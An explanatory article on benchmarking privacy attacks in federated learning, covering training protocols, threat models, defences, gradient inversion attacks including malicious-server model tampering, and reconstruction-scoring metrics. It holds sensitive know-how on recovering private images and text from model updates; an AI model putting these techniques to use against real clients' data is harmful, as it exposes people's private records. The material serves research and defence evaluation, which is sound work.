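# Benchmarks for comparing privacy attacks on federated and collaborative learning systems

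## What do participants in collaborative training send, and who could exploit it?

Federated learning (FL) trains a machine learning model on data that stays with its owners. The participants, or clients, may be phones, hospitals or banks. Each client trains a copy of a shared model on its own records and sends the resulting model update to a server, which combines the updates to improve the shared model. *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data* (McMahan, Moore and colleagues, 2016), a paper from Google, introduced the method for the photos and typed text on people's phones. Google has since used it for next-word prediction and emoji suggestion in its Gboard keyboard, and Apple for speech recognition in Siri. Hospitals have trained on medical records this way, and banks on payment data (Daly, Xiao and colleagues, 2026, *Toward provably private learning from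 federated data*).

Federated learning (FL) is a form of collaborative learning, in which several parties train a model together while each keeps its data private. *From Euclidean to Graph-Structured Data* (Bourgerie, Girdzijauskas and Fodor, 2026) also includes decentralised learning in this category, where participants exchange updates directly, without a central server. In every arrangement, the parties must send messages that depend on their private data. A privacy attack tries to infer facts about that data from the messages or the finished model. Benchmarks compare such attacks under common conditions.

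### One round of training

Training proceeds in rounds, and Avent, Kairouz and colleagues (2019), in *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning*, break a round into five steps.

1. The server selects some clients. Phones usually qualify only while they are idle, charging and on free wi-fi.
2. The selected clients download the current model.
3. Each client computes an update from its own data.
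4. The server collects the updates and combines them, often without waiting for the slowest devices.
5. The server changes the shared model accordingly, and the next round begins.

A typical phone application involves 50 to 5,000 devices per round and 500 to 10,000 rounds, spread over one to ten days.

The third step determines what there is to attack. It is based on the gradient, a list with one number for each model parameter that indicates how to change that parameter to reduce the model's error on given examples. In the simplest form of FL, FedSGD (federated stochastic gradient descent), each client averages the gradients of one batch of examples and sends that average. The server then averages the clients' gradients, weighting each client by its number of examples, and uses the result to move the model one small step. Training this way is slow because every step requires a round of communication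 and phones upload slowly.

FedAvg (federated averaging) has the client do more work before it reports. The client cuts its data into batches, takes a training step on each, and goes through the whole dataset several times. The number of local updates is

U = E × N / B

where N is the number of examples the client holds, B the batch size and E the number of passes, or epochs. A client with 640 images, batches of 64 and 5 epochs takes 10 steps in each epoch and 50 in all. It then sends a single message, its changed model. The server knows the model it handed out at the start of the round, so it can subtract, and what remains is the total change over the 50 steps. In the experiments of McMahan and colleagues this saved a great deal of traffic: training needed 10 to 100 times fewer rounds than with one step per round.

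The two forms are quite different for an attacker, and Du, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *SoK*, distinguish them by what the server receives. Under FedSGD, it receives an exact gradient computed at a model it knows. Under FedAvg, in the example above, it receives the sum of 50 gradients. The client computed only the first at a model the server has seen, and the other 49 at intermediate models that existed only on the client. Each image contributed to five of the 50 gradients. Much of the attack literature nonetheless assumes a single step on a single batch. Du and colleagues criticise this assumption because clients in working systems train for several epochs on small batches.

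An update never contains more information than the data behind it, and usually contains much less, but it may still contain the sensitive part. *Practical Secure Aggregation for Federated Learning on User-Held Data* (Bonawitz, Ivanov and colleagues, 2016) gives an example that requires hardly any attack. A model that predicts the next word on a keyboard commonly has at least one parameter for each word in its vocabulary, and the gradient for that parameter is non-zero only if the user typed the word. Anyone who can read the update can therefore list the words the user typed. McMahan and colleagues had made much the same point in a footnote to the paper that launched the field. It is therefore odd that *On the Security and Privacy of Federated Learning*, a survey of attacks and defences by Jimenez-Gutierrez, Falkouskaya and colleagues (2025), describes updates as changes in weights that "do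 not reflect private or personal information about the users."

### Dividing features or layers

So far every client has held the same kind of record about different people, but two companies may instead hold different facts about the same people, as a bank and a retailer in one city would. Vertical federated learning (VFL) trains one model across both sets of facts. *Vertical Federated Learning* (Liu, Kang and colleagues, 2022) describes the process. The parties first use a cryptographic matching technique to identify the customers they share without revealing the rest. Then, for each batch of customers, every party runs its part of the model on its own features and sends the output to the party that holds the labels, such as which loans went bad. That "active" party combines the outputs, computes the error, and sends each "passive" party the gradient of the error with respect to that party's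 output. The passive parties use these gradients to adjust their parts of the model.

Two features of this exchange affect privacy. The outgoing message has a separate entry for each customer, whereas a FedSGD client sends only an average over its batch. The exchange also continues after training, because no party holds the whole model. The parties must all cooperate on every later prediction (collaborative inference), so messages about new customers are sent for as long as the model is in use.

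Split learning divides the network by layers. In its simplest configuration, the client holds the data and runs the first few layers, up to a "cut layer". It sends that layer's output, called smashed data, to a server. The server runs the remaining layers, computes the error, and backpropagates to get the gradient at the cut layer, which it returns so that the client can train its own layers. The server needs the labels to do this, unless the client also holds the last layers, as in a U-shaped variant. Split learning coincides with VFL when the parties hold different features and the active party has its own layers to train. Avent and colleagues thought that how much the smashed data reveal would probably depend on the application and the configuration, and they listed a formal privacy analysis of split learning as an open problem.

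### Who could attack, and what they want

Researchers distinguish training among a few institutions (cross-silo FL) from training among very many devices (cross-device FL). Cross-silo FL typically has between 2 and 100 clients. The server can address each one by name, and each may take part in every round, so an attacker can collect many updates computed from the same records. Cross-device FL may have billions of clients, and the server cannot address a particular device. Avent and colleagues expected a phone to participate only once in training a given model, but in one English-language Gboard model that Daly and colleagues describe, a single device could have contributed up to eight times in 5,000 rounds.

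Most research on reconstruction assumes an honest-but-curious server, which runs the protocol correctly but stores and analyses everything it receives. This is a fair model of an insider or intruder who can read the server's data but cannot deploy new code there. A malicious server changes the model or the protocol to extract data, for instance by sending clients a model with parameters chosen so that their updates expose individual examples. Clients that check for such changes might notice them.

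Another client may also be the attacker. It sees the shared model in each round it joins, which reflects the combined effect of everyone else's data. How much this reveals depends heavily on the number of clients. If two hospitals train together by simple averaging, either can double the average, subtract its own model, and recover the other's model exactly. With thousands of phones in a round, the same subtraction leaves only the sum of thousands of models. An eavesdropper who intercepts a client's messages sees what the server sees from that client, although ordinary encryption of the connection should prevent this. The attacker may also be someone outside training, such as an engineer who receives the trained models or anyone who later obtains a deployed one.

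What these attackers want falls under three headings in the taxonomy of NIST (2025), the US standards agency:

- **Reconstruction** recovers the data themselves: a face, an X-ray, a sentence. Gradient inversion is reconstruction from a model update, usually by a search for inputs whose gradient matches the one the client sent.
- **Membership inference** decides whether a given record was in the training data. This sounds modest until one asks what the data are. If a model was trained only on patients of an HIV clinic, membership discloses the diagnosis.
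- **Property inference** learns a general fact about a client's data, such as the share of one ethnic group among a hospital's patients, which need not concern any individual.

Results for one of these goals are weak evidence about the others. A reconstruction may be too blurred to show a face, but the same update could still be enough to tell whether a known photograph was in the batch.

### Two defences

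Secure aggregation uses cryptography to show the server only the sum of the clients' updates. In the protocol of Bonawitz and colleagues, every pair of users agrees on a random mask, which one adds to their update and the other subtracts from theirs. If the private values are 5 and 7 and the mask is 20, the server receives 25 and −13, which look like noise separately but add up to 12. The real protocol does its arithmetic modulo a fixed number, so each masked value looks uniformly random. If a phone drops out, the masks it shares with other users would not cancel. Users therefore also give one another encrypted shares of their secrets, so that those who remain can help the server remove the missing user's masks. A second mask on each update protects a user whom the server wrongly reports as missing. In the keyboard example, the server would learn that at least one person typed a word, but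 not who. Secure aggregation does not limit what the sum itself reveals, and it would not help at all in the case of the two hospitals.

Differential privacy (DP) does limit what an output reveals. It is a guarantee, obtained with random noise, that one person's data changes the probability of any result by at most a limited factor. Formally, a randomised procedure A is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for any two datasets D and D′ that differ in one person's data and any set S of possible outputs,

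P(A(D) ∈ S) ≤ e^ε · P(A(D′) ∈ S) + δ.

A smaller ε gives a stronger guarantee, and δ is a small allowance for failure. In FL, "one person's data" often means all the data on one client. A trusted server can add the noise, each client can add its own (which reduces accuracy much more), or the clients can add it jointly, each contributing a little before secure aggregation.

*Federated Learning in Practice* (Daly, Eichner and colleagues, 2024) reports that Google had launched more than thirty Gboard language models with ε between 0.994 and 13.69. The limiting factor e^ε is about 2.7 at the lower end and over 800,000 at the upper end, where the bound is so loose that it rules out little by itself. The bound describes the worst case, and real attacks may get nowhere near it. For text selection on Android, the clients' joint noise was too small for any meaningful formal guarantee, and Google relied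 on an empirical audit of what the model had memorised. In cases like these, the privacy claim depends partly on how well attacks perform, and therefore on whether those attacks were strong.

In Google's newest system, phones upload encrypted training data instead of gradients, and only approved programs running inside secure hardware can decrypt it. The operator sees only the noisy results, so a curious server has no gradients to invert. However, a break in the hardware would expose the raw data, which is why Avent and colleagues argued in 2019 that sending raw examples to secure hardware was much less desirable than sending it gradients. The 2026 paper by Daly and colleagues, which shares two authors with the 2019 paper, acknowledges that current secure hardware has known limitations.

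### Why attacks needed a benchmark

A benchmark in this field fixes the data, models, attacks and scores, as well as the threat model, which states what the attacker sees, knows and may do. With all of these fixed, a reader can attribute a difference between two results to the attacks. Without a benchmark, if one attack recovers sharp images and another recovers blurry ones, the first may be better, or it may have had smaller images, an untrained network or extra information about the batch.

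Results from early gradient inversion papers are hard to compare. *FEDLAD* (Baglin, Zhu and Hadfield, 2024) tabulates what the papers behind four of the best-known attacks originally reported. *Deep Leakage from Gradients*, the 2019 paper that started this line of work, tested its attack on small pictures such as handwritten digits, and only on networks with random initial weights. It reported one image score, the mean squared error between original and reconstructed pixels. The paper on GradInversion, a later attack, used trained networks and ImageNet, a much larger and more varied collection of photographs. It reported PSNR, which is also based on pixel error, and LPIPS, which compares images through the features of a neural network. The two papers share no score, dataset or kind of model. None of the four papers measured how much computation its attack needed or tested it inside a running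 federated system.

Membership inference attacks have also been hard to compare. The survey *Upholding Robustness in Federated Learning* (2026) gives one attack's accuracy on four image datasets, and another's accuracy and "loss reduction rate" on only two of them.

Avent and colleagues called for standard metrics and benchmark datasets for FL as early as 2019. *FEDLAD* supplies them for gradient inversion by rerunning the attacks in one codebase, assuming an honest-but-curious server that may not alter the model. The evaluator scores the attacks by measuring the distance between the reconstructed and original images. This scoring falls outside the threat model because a real attacker does not have the originals and cannot check which reconstructions are correct.

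## How does an attacker rebuild data from a gradient?

A client computes its gradient by running private data through a model that the server also holds, so the server can run the same calculation on any data and compare the result with what the client sent. Most gradient inversion attacks build on this. *Exploring the Vulnerabilities of Federated Learning* (Guo, Wang and colleagues, 2025) sorts them into three families. Optimisation attacks adjust a guess until its gradient matches the client's. Generative attacks use a second neural network to produce the guess. Analytic attacks solve for the data with algebra. All the examples below assume FedSGD.

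### Adjusting a guess until it fits

A model with a single weight illustrates the principle. The model multiplies its input x by the weight w, and its loss (the measure of error) is half the squared difference between the result and the label y. The gradient for the weight is then (wx − y) × x. Suppose w is 2, the label is 1 and the private input is 0.8. The client sends (1.6 − 1) × 0.8 = 0.48. An attacker who knows w and y starts with a guess of 0.5, which gives a gradient of (1 − 1) × 0.5 = 0. The squared distance between 0 and 0.48 has a negative derivative with respect to the guess, so the attacker increases the guess to reduce the distance. A small step takes the guess to 0.596, with a gradient of 0.114, and further steps lead to 0.8.

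However, an input of −0.3 also gives 0.48. An attacker whose first guess is below 0.25 ends up at −0.3, unless they can rule that answer out, for example because they know that inputs are pixel values between 0 and 1. Attacks on real networks have the same two difficulties, with thousands of unknowns. Several inputs can fit the gradient, and the starting point affects which one the search finds.

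In general, the attacker solves

minimise over x:  D(g, g(x, y)) + λ · ω(x)

where g is the client's gradient and g(x, y) is the gradient the attacker computes for guessed inputs x with labels y. D is a distance between the two. The prior, ω(x), is a penalty on guesses that do not look like real data, and λ sets how much it counts. The usual procedure for images has five steps.

1. Recover the labels from the gradient of the last layer.
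2. Fill x with random noise.
3. Compute the gradient of this dummy data through the shared model.
4. Measure its distance from the client's gradient and add the penalty.
5. Change the pixels slightly in the direction that lowers the total, and return to step 3.

Guo and colleagues repeat the loop 24,000 times in their tests. Step 5 takes a lot of computation because the attacker has to differentiate a gradient.

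The first step, finding the label, is easy for a single image, as Zhao, Mopuri and Bilen (2020) showed in *iDLG*. A classifier gives each class a score and turns the scores into probabilities. With the usual cross-entropy loss, the derivative of the loss with respect to a class's score is the class's probability p, or p − 1 for the true class. If the model gives cat, dog and horse probabilities of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3 and the picture shows a dog, the three derivatives are 0.2, −0.5 and 0.3. In the last layer, the gradients of a class's weights are that class's derivative times the layer's inputs. Those inputs are never negative if they come out of a ReLU, a function that replaces negative values with zero, so the class with negative weight gradients is the label.

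Averaging over a batch makes these signs harder to read. In *See through Gradients*, Yin, Mallya and colleagues (2021) take the most negative entry for each class and, for a batch of K images, pick the K classes with the lowest values. This assumes that no class appears twice, which they consider generally true of random batches much smaller than ImageNet's 1,000 classes. If the classes are equally common, the assumption holds for about 97% of batches of 8 images but only about 32% of batches of 48, the largest size they attacked.

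### What DLG, Inverting Gradients and GradInversion changed

*Deep Leakage from Gradients* (Zhu, Liu and Han, 2019) introduced the simplest version of the attack, now known as DLG. It searches for images and labels together by minimising the squared Euclidean distance between gradients, and it uses no prior. Its optimiser, L-BFGS, estimates the curvature of the problem from earlier steps and needs a smooth network, so Zhu and colleagues replaced ReLU with the sigmoid, a smooth S-shaped function, and removed strides, which make a layer skip positions in the image. Reordering the images in a batch doesn't change the average gradient, so a batch of N images has N! equally good solutions, which made the search very slow. Updating one image at a time fixed this.

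Geiping, Bauermeister and colleagues (2020), in *Inverting Gradients*, replaced both the distance and the optimiser. They argued that the length of a gradient mostly reflects how well the model already fits an example, while its direction carries the information about the image. Their distance therefore ignores length:

D(g, g′) = 1 − (g · g′) / (‖g‖ ‖g′‖)

By this measure, the gradients (3, 4) and (0.3, 0.4) are identical. This helps the attack on trained networks, whose gradients are small. The attack also keeps pixels between 0 and 1 and adds one prior, a penalty on total variation (the sum of the differences between neighbouring pixels), which reduces speckle. It updates the image with Adam, an optimiser that adapts its step sizes. Adam receives only the sign of each derivative, an idea from research on fooling image classifiers. The attack assumes the labels are known. DLG's method gave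 much better images than this attack on the small, smooth, untrained network it was designed for, but it failed on a trained ResNet, a common deep image classifier.

GradInversion, the attack of Yin and colleagues, returned to Euclidean distance, summed over the layers. Its main changes are to the prior. Besides total variation and a penalty on large pixel values, the prior uses the model's batch normalisation layers, which rescale their inputs and store their typical mean and variance. GradInversion penalises images that would produce different values in those layers. It also runs several searches from different noise. These tend to find the right object in slightly different positions, so the attack aligns the results, averages them and pulls every search towards the average.

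A prior can lead the attack to the wrong images. The true images always have a gradient distance of zero, but once a penalty is added, other images may have a lower total. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) prove in *Generative Gradient Inversion via Over-Parameterized Networks in Federated Learning* that this can happen with total variation. An attack without a prior can also fail, because the gradient may not supply enough equations to determine the images. A batch of 128 photographs from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of 32 by 32 pixel images, contains 393,216 unknown values, while the small network that Zhang and colleagues used in one experiment has 330,000 parameters and supplies at most 330,000 equations. When they ran an earlier generative attack on a batch of 128, it matched the gradient almost exactly, but many of the images were still blurred and unlike the originals.

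### Using a generator

An ImageNet picture at the usual 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 colour values, and almost every combination of them looks like static. The attacker can skip most of these by searching only among images that a generator can make. A generator is a network that turns a short list of numbers, the latent vector z, into an image. The objective becomes

minimise over z:  D(g, g(G(z), y)) + λ · R(z)

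where G(z) is the generated image and R(z) penalises latent vectors unlike those the generator saw in training, since these tend to give distorted images. Jeon, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Gradient Inversion with Generative Image Prior*, attacked gradients this way, and *Breaking the Privacy Promise* (2026) still uses their method as its main baseline. The early generators were generative adversarial networks (GANs), which learn by competing with a network that tries to spot fakes. Attackers now use diffusion models as well, according to *A Unified Control Framework for Gradient Inversion Defense in Federated Learning* (2026).

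*Auditing Privacy Defenses in Federated Learning via Generative Gradient Leakage* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) introduces Generative Gradient Leakage (GGL), which adds two ideas. First, GGL accounts for clients that degrade their gradients before sending them. If a client has shrunk each layer's gradient to a maximum length, the attacker can estimate that maximum from the lengths of the gradients it receives. If the client has deleted small entries, the attacker can tell how many from the share of zeros. GGL then applies the same changes to its own dummy gradients before comparing them with the client's. Second, GGL searches with methods that need no derivatives, because small steps in z easily get stuck. Evolution strategies, for example, try many latent vectors, keep the best and sample new ones near them.

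This attack depends on a generator trained on public images that resemble the private ones. Guo and colleagues found that searching the generator's inputs recovers the right kind of image but not the original pixels. If the private photograph shows a face, the attacker gets the best-fitting face the generator can make, which may be somebody else's. Jeon and colleagues showed that an attacker without a generator can train one on the gradients, but must observe many rounds of training to do so.

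CI-Net, the attack of Zhang and colleagues, needs no public images. It starts with an untrained generator, gives it one fixed random input, and adjusts the generator's weights until its images match the gradient. The generator should have more weights than the attacked model has parameters. In a test against the 330,000-parameter network, small generators did badly and larger ones recovered the images almost perfectly, even though the extra weights would seem to make the problem harder. Zhang and colleagues explain that convolutional networks, which build images from small local patterns, fit natural pictures more readily than noise, so the architecture works as a prior. To check this, they attacked gradients computed from four photographs and from four squares of random noise, and CI-Net recovered the photographs but not the noise. The attacker must know the batch size and resolution. A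 more serious restriction is that, in tests by Guo and colleagues, CI-Net worked only when the attacked model used the sigmoid, which most modern image networks do not use.

An attacker can also train a network that takes a gradient as input and outputs the data. *Learning to Invert* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2022) does this with auxiliary data. The attacker holds the shared model, so it can compute the gradients of batches of its own images and make as many training pairs as its data allow. The order of images in a batch is arbitrary, so the training error uses the best matching between the outputs and the true images. A plain three-layer network was enough, and training it took about 1.5 hours on one graphics card. The gradient of a language model such as BERT has about 110 million entries. To shorten the input, Wu and colleagues assign the entries to random groups and sum each group. Their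 main aim was to test defences. The attack needs auxiliary data similar to the client's, and its training pairs come from one version of the shared model, which changes every round.

### Solving for the input

Some layers give away their input without any search. In a fully connected layer, each neuron multiplies every input by its own weight, adds the products and adds a constant called the bias: z = w · x + b. Let c be the derivative of the loss with respect to z. By the chain rule, the gradient for the weights is c · x and the gradient for the bias is c. Hence

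x = (weight gradient) / (bias gradient)

whenever c is not zero. Take one sample with an input of 0.2, and let the bias gradient be 0.3. The weight gradient is 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.06, and 0.06 / 0.3 gives back 0.2. If the layer reads an image directly, each neuron has a weight for every pixel, and the same division recovers the whole picture.

Now suppose the batch has a second sample, with an input of 0.6 and a bias gradient of 0.1 at the same neuron. Its weight gradient is also 0.06. The client sends only the totals, 0.12 for the weight and 0.4 for the bias, or possibly their averages, which have the same ratio. The attacker gets 0.12 / 0.4 = 0.3, a blend of three parts 0.2 to one part 0.6. If the second bias gradient were −0.1, the ratio would be 0 / 0.2 = 0, which does not lie between the two inputs.

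The layer's position matters as much as the batch. Geiping and colleagues prove that if every earlier layer is fully connected, an attacker can work backwards layer by layer to recover a single sample's original input. Image networks usually begin with convolutional layers, though, so the division recovers only the features those layers output.

### Why a malicious server wants one sample per neuron

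A ReLU after the neuron blocks the gradient whenever z is negative, so a sample that does not activate the neuron contributes nothing to its gradients. If only one sample in the batch activates the neuron, the division recovers that sample exactly, however large the batch. A server that chooses the model's parameters can try to arrange this.

In *Robbing the Fed*, Fowl, Geiping and colleagues (2021) insert an extra layer at the front of the network. Every neuron in it measures the same quantity, such as the image's average brightness, but each activates above a different cutoff. Suppose the cutoffs are 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6 and the batch has three images with brightness 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7. The first neuron activates for all three and the second for the two brighter ones. The server also sets the next layer so that an image contributes equally to the gradients of every neuron it activates. Subtracting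 the second neuron's gradients from the first's then leaves only the contribution of the image with brightness 0.3, and dividing the remaining weight gradient by the remaining bias gradient recovers that image exactly. The server needs a rough idea of how brightness varies in the clients' images, which it can get from a small sample of similar pictures. Images that fall between the same two cutoffs still blend, so more neurons help. Fowl and colleagues calculate that with 156 cutoffs, the attack should recover more than half of a batch of 64 images perfectly.

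The Fishing attack, from *Fishing for User Data in Large-Batch Federated Learning via Gradient Magnification* (Wen, Geiping and colleagues, 2022), changes only the weights and biases of the last layer and adds no new layers. For each image, the gradient passed back from the last layer to the rest of the network is a sum over classes. Each class contributes its weights multiplied by p, the model's probability for that class, or by p − 1 if it is the true class. The server sets the weights of every class except one, say goldfish, to zero, so only the goldfish term remains. It also raises the biases of the other classes until the model gives goldfish a probability near 0 for every image. The goldfish term is then close to −1 times the goldfish weights for a goldfish image and almost zero for any other image. The averaged gradient for the rest of the network therefore comes almost entirely from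 goldfish images.

If the batch contains several goldfish images, the server separates them by setting a threshold on one feature so that only images below it contribute much to the gradient. If each of ten goldfish images has a 0.1 chance of falling below the threshold, the probability that exactly one does is 10 × 0.1 × 0.9⁹, or about 0.39. Wen and colleagues prove that a server that knows the feature's distribution can always isolate one image with probability at least 1/e, about 0.37. The server then passes the resulting gradient, which is essentially that of one image, to an ordinary attack such as Inverting Gradients.

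Clients can notice an altered model in several ways. They agree on the architecture beforehand, so an extra layer stands out. A layer with identical rows, or a last layer that is nearly all zeros, does not look like the result of normal training, and the altered model tends to produce strange losses and gradients. Carletti, Foggia and colleagues (2025), in *On the Detectability of Active Gradient Inversion Attacks in Federated Learning*, built client-side checks for improbable weights and abnormal losses and gradients, and used them to detect four newer attacks, some of them designed to escape notice. The checks need no change to the training protocol, but clients have to run them. Fowl and colleagues point out that a server can shuffle the rows of the added layer and mix in random ones, so clients may miss the change if they only glance at the parameters.

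Analytic attacks can sometimes work even when the server follows the protocol. Du and colleagues wrote that an honest-but-curious server could use them only to reconstruct a single image from a shallow model, but that is out of date. *Cascading Gradient Inversion via LT-Code Inspired Peeling in Federated Learning* (Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi, 2026) describes an attack that first recovers the samples that are alone on some neuron, then subtracts their contributions from the gradients of the other neurons. In the example above, suppose that a second neuron responds only to the sample with input 0.2. The attacker recovers that sample there, works out its label, and uses the known model to compute its share of the blended neuron's gradients, 0.06 and 0.3. Subtracting that share leaves gradients of 0.06 and 0.1, and dividing the first by the second gives 0.6, the other sample.

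Each subtraction can leave another sample alone on some neuron, so the process can repeat. Earlier attacks could isolate only samples on the outside of the batch, because a neuron responds to everything on one side of a flat boundary. Once those samples are subtracted, samples further in become the outside. Using this attack, an honest-but-curious server recovered 94–100% of ImageNet batches of up to 128 images from one round of FedSGD. It requires a fully connected first layer followed by ReLU, which excludes the usual convolutional networks.

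### What a fair comparison must hold equal

Some attacks combine these families. Fishing ends with an optimisation attack, and *Gradient Inversion through Linear and Affine Subspace Constraints* (Bouros and Liavas, 2026) guides gradient matching using the fact that a fully connected layer's gradients are linear combinations of its inputs. For a benchmark, an attack's assumptions matter more than its family. All the attacks below use the shared model and the client's gradient, and most assume that the attacker knows the batch size and the image resolution.

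| Attack | What else it needs | Server |
|---|---|---|
| DLG | A smooth network without strides | Honest-but-curious |
| Inverting Gradients | The labels | Honest-but-curious |
| GradInversion | Labels that do not repeat, batch-normalisation statistics | Honest-but-curious |
| GGL | A generator trained on similar public images | Honest-but-curious |
| CI-Net | The labels and, in Guo and colleagues' tests, sigmoid activations | Honest-but-curious |
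| Learning to Invert | Auxiliary data similar to the client's | Honest-but-curious |
| Robbing the Fed | The spread of a simple quantity such as brightness, freedom to add a layer | Malicious |
| Fishing | Freedom to set the last layer, a second attack to finish | Malicious |
| Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi's attack | A fully connected first layer with ReLU | Either |

Du and colleagues rank such assumptions by how easily a real server could meet them. General knowledge about images, such as their smoothness, is among the easiest to get. Knowledge of the clients' data distribution is harder, and batch-normalisation statistics are harder still, because clients need not upload them and designers can replace those layers. Malicious behaviour comes last, since clients could detect it. Wen and colleagues disagree with placing it last. They argue that users cannot control what the server sends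 them, so they should treat every model they receive as untrusted.

*Evaluating Gradient Inversion Attacks and Defenses in Federated Learning* (2021) found that some attacks became much weaker without their strongest assumptions. The label "honest-but-curious" also needs checking. Fowl and colleagues observe that many attacks described this way were tested on unusually wide networks or special activation functions that make reconstruction easier. A server that picked such a model for that reason would not be honest.

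## How is the quality of a reconstruction scored?

The person running a benchmark has the original data and can compare the reconstruction with it, but the score depends on which comparison they choose. Carletti, Foggia and colleagues (2025), in *SoK: Gradient Inversion Attacks in Federated Learning*, reviewed 107 publications and sorted the scores into two groups. Similarity scores measure how close the reconstruction is to the original. Recognition scores measure whether a person or a model can still tell what, or whom, the picture shows. Carletti and colleagues conclude that the traditional similarity scores often understate the privacy risk of an imperfect reconstruction. These scores can also overstate it.

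### Four similarity scores

Mean squared error (MSE) is the average squared difference between corresponding pixels. PSNR, the peak signal-to-noise ratio, puts the same quantity on a logarithmic scale. For pixel values between 0 and 1,

PSNR = −10 · log₁₀(MSE)

in decibels (dB), so cutting the MSE to a tenth adds 10 dB. A higher PSNR means a closer match. Both scores favour pictures in which no pixel is far off, whether or not the picture is legible.

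MSE and PSNR can score an unreadable reconstruction above a readable one. Suppose the private image is a photograph of a handwritten note, where the paper has the value 0.9 and the ink has the value 0.5 and covers 5% of the pixels. One attack recovers the note perfectly except that every pixel is 0.1 too bright. The note is still readable, and the MSE is 0.1² = 0.01, which gives a PSNR of 20 dB. Another attack blurs the image into a uniform 0.88, the average pixel value. The paper is now off by 0.02 and the ink by 0.38, so the MSE is 0.95 × 0.02² + 0.05 × 0.38² = 0.0076 and the PSNR is 21.2 dB, which are both better scores even though the writing is gone.

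SSIM, the structural similarity index, compares brightness, contrast and structure. For two image patches x and y,

SSIM = [(2μₓμᵧ + C₁)(2σₓᵧ + C₂)] / [(μₓ² + μᵧ² + C₁)(σₓ² + σᵧ² + C₂)]

where μ is a patch's mean, σ² its variance and σₓᵧ the covariance of the two patches. C₁ and C₂ are small constants, usually 0.0001 and 0.0009, that keep the fraction stable. The score runs from −1 to 1, and identical patches score 1. Treating the whole note as one patch, the over-bright copy scores 0.99 and the blank one 0.11, which is the right order.

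Software usually calculates SSIM in many small windows and averages them. If writing fills only a fifth of a page, the remaining windows show plain paper in both the original and a blank reconstruction. Those windows score almost 1, so the blank reconstruction gets about 0.8. Because of this problem, *LightSplit* (2026), a paper on defending split learning, also scores the foreground alone for pictures with large black backgrounds. *PrivHAR-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for privacy filters on video, calculates SSIM and PSNR only inside a box around the relevant region.

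LPIPS, short for learned perceptual image patch similarity, passes the original and reconstructed images through a neural network trained on pictures and adds up the differences between the network's internal features. A lower score means the images are more similar. LPIPS depends less than MSE on exact alignment, which matters because attacks on trained networks often recover an object in slightly the wrong place. LPIPS has no natural unit, though, and its values depend on the network used, so scores calculated with different networks are not directly comparable. *MAUI* (2025), an attack paper, specifies AlexNet.

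### Matching reconstructions to originals

The order of the images in a batch does not affect their average gradient, so an attack can recover every image perfectly and still score poorly if the evaluator matches reconstructions to originals in the order the attack outputs them. Recovering the labels first removes some of the ambiguity, but images of the same class can still be swapped.

Benchmarks match reconstructions to originals with the Hungarian algorithm, which finds the one-to-one pairing with the lowest total distance. For example, reconstruction R1 might have LPIPS distances of 0.10 to original A and 0.20 to original B, while R2 has distances of 0.15 to A and 0.60 to B. Matching the closest pair first would put R1 with A and leave R2 with B, for a total of 0.70. The Hungarian algorithm matches R1 with B and R2 with A, for a total of 0.35.

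Baglin and colleagues match reconstructions to original images by minimizing LPIPS. They consider PSNR, which earlier studies used, inadequate because it doesn't account for objects that have moved. A wrong pairing affects every score computed from it, including LPIPS. Optimal matching also makes the attack look slightly better than it is, because even random noise gets its best possible pairing, and a larger batch offers more pairings.

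*SoK: Data Reconstruction Attacks Against Machine Learning Models* (Rui Wen, Liu and colleagues, 2025), which covers reconstruction from finished models as well as from gradients, uses a different rule. It pairs each reconstruction with its closest original and allows several reconstructions to share one. It reports coverage, the share of originals that are the closest match for at least one reconstruction. If an attack returns 100 versions of the same face from a 100-image dataset, the average distance may be small, but coverage is only 1%.

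Coverage depended heavily on the score used to define "closest". One attack, which calculates training images from a finished model's weights, covered 24.28% of a set of 20,000 celebrity photographs when Rui Wen and colleagues matched by SSIM, but 0.57% when they matched the same reconstructions by PSNR. For DLG, the only one of the ten attacks they tested that works from gradients, coverage in the corresponding test was 52% by SSIM and 2% by PSNR. Both attacks produced very poor images, with an average PSNR of about 10 or 11 dB. When Rui Wen and colleagues excluded low-quality reconstructions, the correlation between SSIM coverage and PSNR coverage rose from 0.429 to 0.993. The choice of matching score therefore matters most when the reconstructions are poor, and a careless choice can then make a bad attack look successful.

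### Agreement with human judgement

The most direct way to check these scores is to ask people what they can recognise. In *Privacy Assessment on Reconstructed Images*, Sun, Gazagnadou and colleagues (2023) attacked 70 image classifiers, 14 for each of five datasets, mainly with the Inverting Gradients attack. Five people judged each reconstruction, and the majority answer was used. For everyday objects, the judges chose from 20 classes, including the right one, or answered "none". For faces and dog breeds, they saw an original beside a reconstruction, with some pairs deliberately mismatched, and said whether both showed the same person or breed.

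Sun and colleagues then ranked the 14 models in each dataset by how much they leaked, once according to the judges and once according to each score. They compared the rankings with Kendall's τ, which is the share of model pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. A τ of 0.47 means agreement on about 74% of pairs, compared with 50% by chance. The table shows the absolute value of τ because low scores are good on some measures and bad on others. The Fréchet inception distance (FID) compares the features of two whole sets of images without pairing them. SemSim is Sun and colleagues' new score.

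| Dataset | PSNR | MSE | SSIM | LPIPS | FID | SemSim |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 (objects) | 0.47 | 0.43 | 0.29 | 0.40 | 0.56 | 0.71 |
| Caltech-101 (objects) | 0.56 | 0.55 | 0.52 | 0.41 | 0.16 | 0.69 |
| Imagenette (objects) | 0.43 | 0.55 | 0.51 | 0.59 | 0.43 | 0.70 |
| CelebA (faces) | 0.56 | 0.55 | 0.53 | 0.45 | 0.10 | 0.69 |
| Stanford Dogs (breeds) | 0.35 | 0.27 | 0.30 | 0.39 | 0.32 | 0.59 |

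No established score is consistently the best. LPIPS matches human judgments better than PSNR, MSE and SSIM do on Imagenette and Stanford Dogs, but it matches them least well of the four on Caltech-101 and on faces, where a privacy score matters most. FID is the best of the established scores on CIFAR-100 but almost useless on faces, which makes sense because a set of realistic faces of strangers can have the same overall statistics as the set of real clients' faces.

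SemSim does better because Sun and colleagues trained it on the judges' answers. A network learns to place an original close to its recognisable reconstructions and far from its unrecognisable ones, and the distance between two images is the score. For each row of the table, they trained it on data from the other four datasets. A version trained on reconstructions from Inverting Gradients also worked on those from three other attacks, with τ between 0.73 and 0.75. SemSim needs human labels, and Sun and colleagues expect it to do worse on data very unlike its training images.

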